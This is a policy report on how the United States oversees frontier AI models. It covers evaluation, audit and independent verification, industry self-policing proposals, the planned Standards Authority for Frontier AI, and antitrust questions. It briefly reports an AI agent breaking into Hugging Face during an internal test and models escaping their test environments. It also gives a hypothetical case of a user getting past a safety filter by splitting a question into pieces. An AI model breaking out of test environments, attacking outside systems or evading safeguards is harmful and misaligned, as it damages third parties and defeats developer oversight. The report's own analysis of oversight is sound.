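# Industry-Led AI Evaluation Bodies and Mandatory Risk Reporting to Government in US Policy

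## Background: how the United States oversees advanced AI today

The United States relies mainly on voluntary arrangements to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence systems. No federal law requires developers to let outsiders examine these systems before release, or to tell the government when their own staff find something dangerous. A small center in the Department of Commerce tests models whose developers agree to it, and six technology executives have signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump. Binding rules come from the states. *United States*, a late November 2026 summary by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027. Several bills in Congress would go further than either law by requiring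 audits and tests before release, but none has been enacted.

### Which models and which dangers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training by processing text, images and other data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but "most capable" works poorly in a statute because nobody knows what a model can do until somebody tests it. Lawmakers have therefore looked for something a company can count in advance, usually the amount of arithmetic training requires.

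The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, sets its threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, where an operation is one elementary calculation such as a multiplication. Any later fine-tuning by the developer counts toward the total. A chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, while 100,000 such chips running together without pause would take between eleven and twelve days.

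Training compute is only a proxy for danger. An inefficient training run may exceed the threshold and produce a mediocre model, while an efficient one may stay below it and produce a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the threshold at least every two years, taking such efficiency gains into account, but could only raise it. Raising it would keep smaller companies below the threshold as computing gets cheaper, but would not address dangerous models that developers have learned to train with less compute.

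Other bills set thresholds in dollars. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices, if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. It would not cover a model that has never been released, because such a model earns nothing from customers. The FRONTIER Act also uses dollar thresholds to sort companies by size. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, and the duties are heavier.

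These bills address catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available toward a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a hiring model that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants, and a hundred deaths in a hundred separate incidents. It also excludes a stock market crash, because the bill does not count the value of equity as "property".

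### Evaluation, compliance audit and verification

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, uses "third-party assessment" as a general term for outsiders assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying an AI system in its explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The differences between these jobs matter a lot in legislation, and a hypothetical company can help illustrate them.

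Suppose a developer called Halyard has trained a model called H-4 and published a frontier AI framework, which is a company's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In the framework, Halyard promises to test every new model on 200 problems about making nerve agents. If a model solves more than 40, Halyard will add a filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons and require a second employee's approval before any employee can copy the model's weights.

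An evaluation is a test of the model. Testers give H-4 the 200 problems, mark its answers and find that it solves 62. That score shows how H-4 did on those problems, but not whether a malicious amateur could use the answers to make a weapon or whether Halyard should release the model. The score itself may also mislead because, as CDT cautions, it remains notoriously difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

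A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own plan. The auditor reads Halyard's test logs, sees that 62 is more than 40, confirms that engineers switched on the filter before release, and checks the access records for any copy of the weights that only one person approved. Halyard passes because everything is in order. The auditor doesn't assess whether 40 was a sensible number, because Halyard chose it and the audit takes the plan as given. The FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to commission such an audit every year.

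A verifier assessing adequacy judges the plan as well as the company's conduct. The verifier might discover that a patient user can defeat the filter by breaking one forbidden question into ten innocent ones. Or the plan might cover public release but not Halyard's own staff, who have been using an unfiltered H-4 for months. In either case, Halyard passes the audit because it kept all its promises, but fails the verification because those promises were too weak.

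The FRONTIER Act would give this second job to independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies licensed by the government. Very large developers would have to retain them, and they would report at least every six months. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that favors the bill, contrasts these verifiers with an auditor who only certifies that a developer is following its own framework. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, compares the verifier's work to crash-testing a product rather than auditing the company's paperwork. The comparison is a little loose, because a verifier under the bill would also judge governance and risk monitoring, which goes beyond testing the product.

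The FRONTIER Act treats risk reduction as adequate when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. If Halyard's safeguards left a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $50 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $50 million a year, and a popular model could easily produce more value than that. So a verifier could in principle accept a small chance of an enormous loss because the product was useful enough. In practice, the verifier would have no such precise probability. The definition contains no formula and leaves much to judgment, which is one reason it matters so much who makes that judgment.

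### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The federal government has an examiner of sorts, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute's job was to understand and define the risks of AI systems and to offer guidance on reducing them. In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers.

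The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the new name on June 3, 2025, in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which presented the center as "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". Nextgov reported that the center would give more attention to commercial AI's potential while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. In a presentation to its advisory committee that month, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the center continued its testing and expanded it in May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

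All five companies joined voluntarily. Congress has never authorized the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, which describes a draft bill that would do so. CAISI therefore depends on the executive branch for its existence and on the companies for access to their models. Lutnick could rename it and change its emphasis by announcement, and no law prevents a successor from doing the same. A developer can also refuse to hand over a model without breaking any statute.

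The center's budget also constrains it. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts the budget at $15 million, which he considers too small for systematic assessment of models, and he calls the result ad hoc governance. The draft that FedScoop described would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, more than six times as much, but the center's guidelines and standards would remain voluntary.

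### The events of 2026

Concern in Washington grew in April, after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. On June 2 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which established voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the order also created a classified government assessment. Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

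Incidents with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, followed that summer. In the best-known case, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, an agent built on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during an internal OpenAI test. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day.

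Trump and the six executives signed their accord at the White House on September 29. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Five weeks later, on November 3, Johnson's party lost the House and the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's forecast, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Data centers may account for much of that figure, so it is weaker evidence of concern about frontier safety than the bills' supporters might want.

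On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that includes federal safety requirements and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had used the same short title in July for a different proposal. Also on November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, without new bill text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the latest legislative outline on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes it as more detailed than those of other large AI companies.

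### What the new Congress changes

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Its sponsors may reintroduce it in the 120th Congress, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee. Lieu told reporters in November that his kill switch bill could still pass before this Congress ends, Broadband Breakfast reported, but there is little sign that it will. The congressional hearings that made news in early December were about the chipmaker Nvidia and the danger of advanced chips reaching China. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), a survey of the field from December 4, mentions no vote on a frontier safety bill and finds no clear consensus on what a final one would contain.

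According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. They will be able to control committees and decide what comes to the floor, but not make law alone. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and that a bill Trump vetoes needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted in favor, an AI bill would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take eleven, along with as many as 31 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks the 60 votes are probably within reach and a veto-proof majority very hard to assemble. The Associated Press reports that Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry",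 so sponsors have to write bills that either he would sign or many Republicans would support.

### Three designs

The proposals that will come back in January fall roughly into three groups. One would leave oversight to industry, either through each company's own controls and hired auditors, as in the September accord, or through an industry-run evaluation body. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on private verifiers whose government licenses can be revoked.

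The remaining camp wants the government to conduct the examinations, or at least to make the final decisions. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), allows that accredited private verifiers may one day help, but lets only the government impose binding consequences. Jacobs objected to the industry's design when she released the SAFE AI outline: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take a different approach, with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

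The camps disagree about what a developer must report, to whom, and how soon. They also disagree about whether an evaluator can be independent of a company that pays its fees, and whether any tests are good enough yet to support a verdict that a model is safe. Another dispute is who should have the power to halt a model judged unsafe, with candidates including the company, a court and a cabinet secretary. Congress also has to resolve disputes over whether a federal law should replace existing state laws and what limits should apply to federal agencies' own use of these models.

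## The case for self-policing and an industry-run evaluation body

The first argument for letting industry lead is that companies have the expertise. The engineers who know a new model best work for the company that trained it, and so do many of the people able to test it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource in the field, and observes that this expertise has increasingly gathered in private companies. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI advisor. None of the three wants to leave companies to themselves, so they have little reason to overstate the industry's expertise. Testing also takes a lot of computing power, because evaluators may have to run a model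 through thousands of long tasks. Developers already own the computers, while CAISI has to cover staff and computing from a budget of about $15 million.

Another argument is speed. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August and now chairs it, wants regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace with the technology, according to Stanford GSB (2026), which hosted him in June. Models soon learn to pass any fixed test, so a test that Congress wrote into law in January might be uninformative by the summer. A private body could replace the test in weeks. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act allows up to two years between reviews of its computing threshold.

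Government review could also give Chinese developers time to catch up. If an American developer releases a new model every four months, a 90-day review would delay each model by three quarters of that interval, and a 30-day review by a quarter, while a Chinese rival could release at once. The review would add less delay if the developer ran its own final tests during it, but companies that measure their lead in months worry about losing even a few weeks.

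The Trump administration has given this concern a lot of weight. Its 2025 plan for AI policy, reproduced in ETO's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for a review of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations opened under President Biden, and for changes to any past FTC order that unduly burdens AI innovation. At the United Nations in September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary of the month by the law firm Fladgate. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued around the same time that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. This is partly right, since a company whose agents damage its customers' systems will lose customers. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on somebody else, as it did when an OpenAI test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in running it.

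The argument about China is against delay, and a compulsory review causes delay whoever conducts it. The argument therefore supports Trump and Zuckerberg, who would leave each company to police itself, more than it supports Hassabis, who would eventually keep models that fail a test off the US market. Other heads of leading developers want different systems. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei favors an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefers a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

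### Voluntary commitments before September 2026

In July 2023, seven American AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration that they would test models before release with help from outsiders, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories that September, and the White House (2024) added Apple the following July, for a total of sixteen. The commitments carried no penalties for breaking them, and each company decided for itself how much testing was enough.

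Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association where developers share safety research and develop good practices. The Forum can't discipline a member or keep a model off the market.

Biden went further in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In his own order of June 2, 2026, he asked companies to voluntarily give the government about a month of access to new models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also sets up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity problems.

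An earlier draft, which Politico published on May 22, would have given the government 90 days. PPC Land, a trade publication, cites an explanation for the change from Craig McDonogh, founder of Ethicore Advisors. He says Trump was due to sign the 90-day version in late May but postponed it after objections from industry and from the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. McDonogh is an outside adviser, so his account is not firm evidence of what happened inside the White House.

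Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order. OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions". The companies risked little by praising the order, because it left them free to refuse.

### The September accord

The accord of September 29 asks more of companies than the June order does, because it covers training as well as release. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The document runs to two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its signatories committed themselves to four layers of control:

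1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

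The third layer is closest to what the FRONTIER Act calls an audit. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". At Halyard, the imaginary developer of H-4, an auditor could satisfy the accord by confirming from the logs that the filter was on. A stricter auditor might argue that a filter users can get around is not operating as intended.

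Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories also didn't agree on one auditor or one method of testing. If six companies each hire a different auditor to judge their own controls, nobody will be able to tell from the results which company is safest. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish common standards, which may eventually solve this problem.

On December 3 administration officials met the companies and announced a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for setting up its internal controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors should therefore be hired about a month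 before the minimum standards are due, and may have to begin with whatever each company already has.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and the text says it may someday make sense to turn the measures into law. A company that broke its commitments would face embarrassment and perhaps an FTC case, because the commission can sue businesses that deceive consumers about their practices. But the FTC would have to be willing to sue, and the administration's 2025 plan told the government to avoid legal theories that burden AI companies.

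### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei had proposed closer scrutiny. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. According to Fladgate's summary, he proposed that outside evaluators get permanent access to companies to verify their safety measures, that frontier developers coordinate on common safety standards, and that democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate with each other. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others, and that Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

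An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees records that the company has kept. An evaluator with permanent access to the company's offices and systems could see a test fail the day it happens and ask why engineers reran it with different settings. The evaluator could also examine models that only the company's staff use, which the June order's pre-release reviews would cover late or not at all.

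It is less clear what these evaluators could do if they found a problem. A pledge does not give them the power to stop a training run or to inform the government over the company's objection. The company can also withdraw access later, so evaluators would learn the most about companies that already wanted outside scrutiny.

Some developers have since made similar promises abroad. In November ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in a "Paris call for AI safety and security" and agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The US government, Google and Meta have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it is not yet clear how anyone would enforce the declaration. Executives from several American developers also attended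 King Charles III's launch of a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace on December 4. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that those principles, which Hassabis backs, are not meant to shape future regulation.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

Hassabis published the most detailed industry proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14, while he was still chief executive. He proposes a "federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation" modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish model weights for anyone to use. Funding would probably come mostly from industry and would have to be enough to attract first-rate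 researchers and pay for large-scale testing.

The body would decide which models count as frontier models by setting score thresholds on a group of benchmarks, which are standard tests with comparable scores. These thresholds could cover a dangerous model trained with too little computing power to meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Choosing the benchmarks would also give the body a lot of influence over who its members are.

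The body would test each model that met the thresholds on its capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It would also look for attempts to bypass safety guardrails and for signs of deception. It would check, among other things, whether the company watermarks AI-generated images and whether the model writes out its reasoning in text that people can read. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on anything related to national security.

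At first the body would consult the developers when writing these tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, because a company that has seen the questions may train its model to answer them without making it safer. Hassabis suggests revising the tests every three months to begin with.

Under the proposal, developers would at first voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment has proved "effective and robust", Hassabis writes, "formalisation could quickly follow", and a frontier model would then have to pass before it could be deployed in the US market. He gives no date for this change and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, so developers who preferred the voluntary stage could prolong it by continuing to find fault with the tests.

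Two other provisions relate to the worry about foreign competition. The rules could apply to frontier models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. A Chinese company would then need to pass the same evaluation to sell its models in the United States, though it could still release them at home without waiting. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the situation became serious enough, which would be an unusual power for an organization funded by those developers.

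The main gap is that the tests come just before release. The agent that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal OpenAI test, and a company might use a powerful model internally for months before offering it to customers. Hassabis encourages developers to keep strong internal security and vet key personnel, but the compulsory stage he proposes applies to deployment.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

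The proposal seemed to be making progress in Washington that summer. Hassabis called his talks with the administration "very positive" and hoped to have the body working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, as Nguyen and colleagues recount. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) described the idea as gaining support.

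Then the White House plan stalled. The fullest account is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the plan, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

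OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The planned body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

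The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also define what companies must do to honor their earlier voluntary commitments. The working group has not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. 李 reports that some members think CAISI lacks the resources to keep up with frontier models and want to add tests to what it already does, but they have not worked out how to divide the job. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers are also undefined.

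The group has discussed several well-known people for senior posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The group had not contacted everyone on the list, so the names are better evidence of the reputation the founders want than of who will run the body.

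SAFA would therefore adopt much of Hassabis's design but leave out two of its most important parts, the federal overseer and the eventual power to keep a model off the market. Without them, it would resemble a better-staffed Frontier Model Forum. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another institution. Stan notes that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation isn't enough for AI. SAFA could still be useful if it gave every developer the same incident form and the same minimum qualifications for auditors, both of which the September accord lacks.

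### Two precedents

Supporters of an industry body usually cite FINRA. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities created in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, is less familiar but in some ways a closer parallel to AI, because it deals with rare disasters in complicated machines.

| | FINRA | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 brokerage firms. Federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join. | Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the US. No statute requires them to join. |
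| Funding | Mostly fees from members | Dues from members |
| Inspection | Regular examinations, with riskier firms examined more often | Visits to each plant about every two years, by teams that include staff from other companies' plants |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions, expulsion of firms and lifetime bans on individuals | Confidential grades that chief executives see; a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs |
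| Public regulator | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects plants itself and can close them |

FINRA also monitors trading for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its members obey it because a broker who loses membership generally can't do business with the public. That leverage comes from the federal membership requirement, without which a firm could resign rather than accept a fine.

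FINRA's record is mixed. Every year it fines firms and bars individuals who have cheated their customers, work that the SEC would otherwise need many more staff to do. But FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his Ponzi scheme, the largest in history. He ran it through his investment advisory business, which was outside FINRA's jurisdiction. The SEC had jurisdiction over that business and also missed the fraud. An AI body that examined only models headed for release would have a similar gap, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company kept for itself.

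FINRA's power to expel members also faces a constitutional limit. FINRA tried to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process. In a preliminary ruling in November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington found that Alpine would probably win its argument that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the government may not give a private body that much unsupervised power. The same principle would apply to the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan. If Congress required companies to pass a private body's evaluation before selling in the US market, it would probably have to put a government agency above that body and let the agency review a failing result before it put a company out of business.

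INPO has much weaker formal powers. Its inspectors visit plants to watch operators at work, and the institute then grades each plant. Chief executives learn one another's grades, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. Since the early 1980s, American plants have run far more reliably, with fewer emergency shutdowns, and none has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

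The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC worked together. INPO had complained about the plant to its owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years, but the company did little until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's board criticizing its management, and top executives soon left. However, neither body prevented a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

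Nuclear operators had two reasons to cooperate that AI developers have only in part. They believed that another accident at any plant might turn the public and the NRC against all of them, and in INPO's early years most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so an operator risked little by letting a colleague from another utility see its mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and staff, and a visiting engineer could learn a lot from watching a rival's model in training. According to Fladgate, Musk has nonetheless proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, which is close to INPO's method. AI developers' sense of a shared fate may also be growing, since Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed by the end of September that models had escaped their test environments.

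### Five unresolved design questions

Nguyen and colleagues think a body modeled on FINRA could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem. They identify five questions its designers have left open and would rather settle them at the start than rebuild the institution after its first crisis.

The first is independence. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but critics worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and draw the board away from public priorities. The CFR article therefore relies more on separating three jobs than on the makeup of a board. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public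 service would then run the evaluations, and the article suggests pairing the RAND Corporation's security expertise with CDT's knowledge of civil rights. Hassabis's body, by contrast, would both write the standards and organize the testing, mostly with industry money. A practical difficulty with the CFR scheme is that someone has to provide the non-industry money every year.

National security raises a problem that FINRA has never faced. A report on exactly how H-4 can help make a nerve agent would be very useful to a terrorist, while a report on a broker's accounts has little military value. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be a very valuable target for spies. If it classified too much, it could become an arm of the intelligence agencies without their protections. If it avoided dangerous subjects, the United States might first learn of a capability from an adversary.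 Under the proposal, the body would publish general ratings, give the developer confidential findings, and classify the details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests.

The body may also lack legitimacy. Allies in Europe and Asia may not accept the judgments of an American body funded by American companies. The public may not trust it if it tests for the risks that worry companies and security agencies but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The article recommends reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups and protecting funding for assessments of people's rights. These changes would make the body more representative, but a wider remit would also give its members more to disagree about and could slow the frequent updates that Hassabis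 wants.

The fourth question concerns access and talent. Evaluators now typically see a model because its developer chooses to show it to them, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time without refusing outright. The proposed remedy is a single agreement covering several years of funding and access, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either, and including models that the company uses only internally. This would address the main gap in Hassabis's proposal. The plan also calls for stable careers in evaluation, with conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships for people who commit to the work, so that evaluators don't treat the job as preparation for a better-paid one at a developer.

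Measurement is the last of the five. There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate can go out of date when a company changes the model. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's result on a particular day, and would have the body state that its early findings are provisional. This is hard to reconcile with the Hassabis plan, which ends by requiring each model to pass before deployment, because provisional findings are useful as advice but a weak basis for keeping a product off the market.

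### Antitrust

An industry body must also avoid breaking competition law. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers that agree on a common test of a model's hacking ability run little risk, because courts generally accept technical standards that leave companies free to compete. An agreement to hold back models would be much harder to defend, because rivals would be limiting what customers can buy.

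A developer that joins a private agreement to slow down because it fears its own models may not be able to use that motive as an antitrust defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense and left it to Congress to decide whether competition was bad for safety.

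Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers can coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate reports that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that doing so could look like "moat digging". He thinks companies already at the frontier might use their cooperation to keep others out.

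The worry has a precedent from the 1980s, when makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire safety association with their own supporters, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit in a widely used electrical code. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. AI developers could similarly write a test that is easy to pass for companies that keep their model weights private and nearly impossible for those that publish them.

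Hassabis's plan would partly address this by exempting startups and universities whose models fall below the frontier and giving open-source developers a voice on the board. SAFA's position looks weaker. Its working group doesn't expect to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, 李 reports, but their models could come under its standards later. Those companies might then have to meet rules that their competitors wrote.

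Government oversight would also help here. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commission rates, which would ordinarily be a clear antitrust violation, because Congress had given the SEC authority to supervise those rates. A federally supervised AI body could seek similar protection if Congress gave an agency comparable authority over its rules. No such agency would supervise SAFA as its founders now plan it. Ferguson might more readily accept a waiver limited to test methods and incident reports, but that waiver would not cover an agreement to delay new models. The kind of slowdown Amodei and Hassabis have in mind would therefore probably need a separate law.

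## The case for private verifiers licensed by the government

The FRONTIER Act would give a federal agency authority over AI testers, a power that SAFA's founders have left out of their plan. The law would define how well a developer has to control catastrophic risk. Private organizations, rather than the agency, would test the models and compete to find the best ways of doing so. The Commerce Department would license these verifiers, and one that did the work badly could lose its license.

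Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation traces the idea to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed for AI in April 2023. In their scheme, the government sets regulatory objectives and licensed private regulators compete on how to achieve them. Fathom has spent two years developing a version based on IVOs. Fathom wants one entity to build a model, a second to test it and a third to set the standard, because a company that does all three is judging its own work.

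### The argument for competing verifiers

Like Hassabis, supporters of the bill want tests that can change faster than federal rules, which often take more than a year to write or amend. In answers to questions about the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

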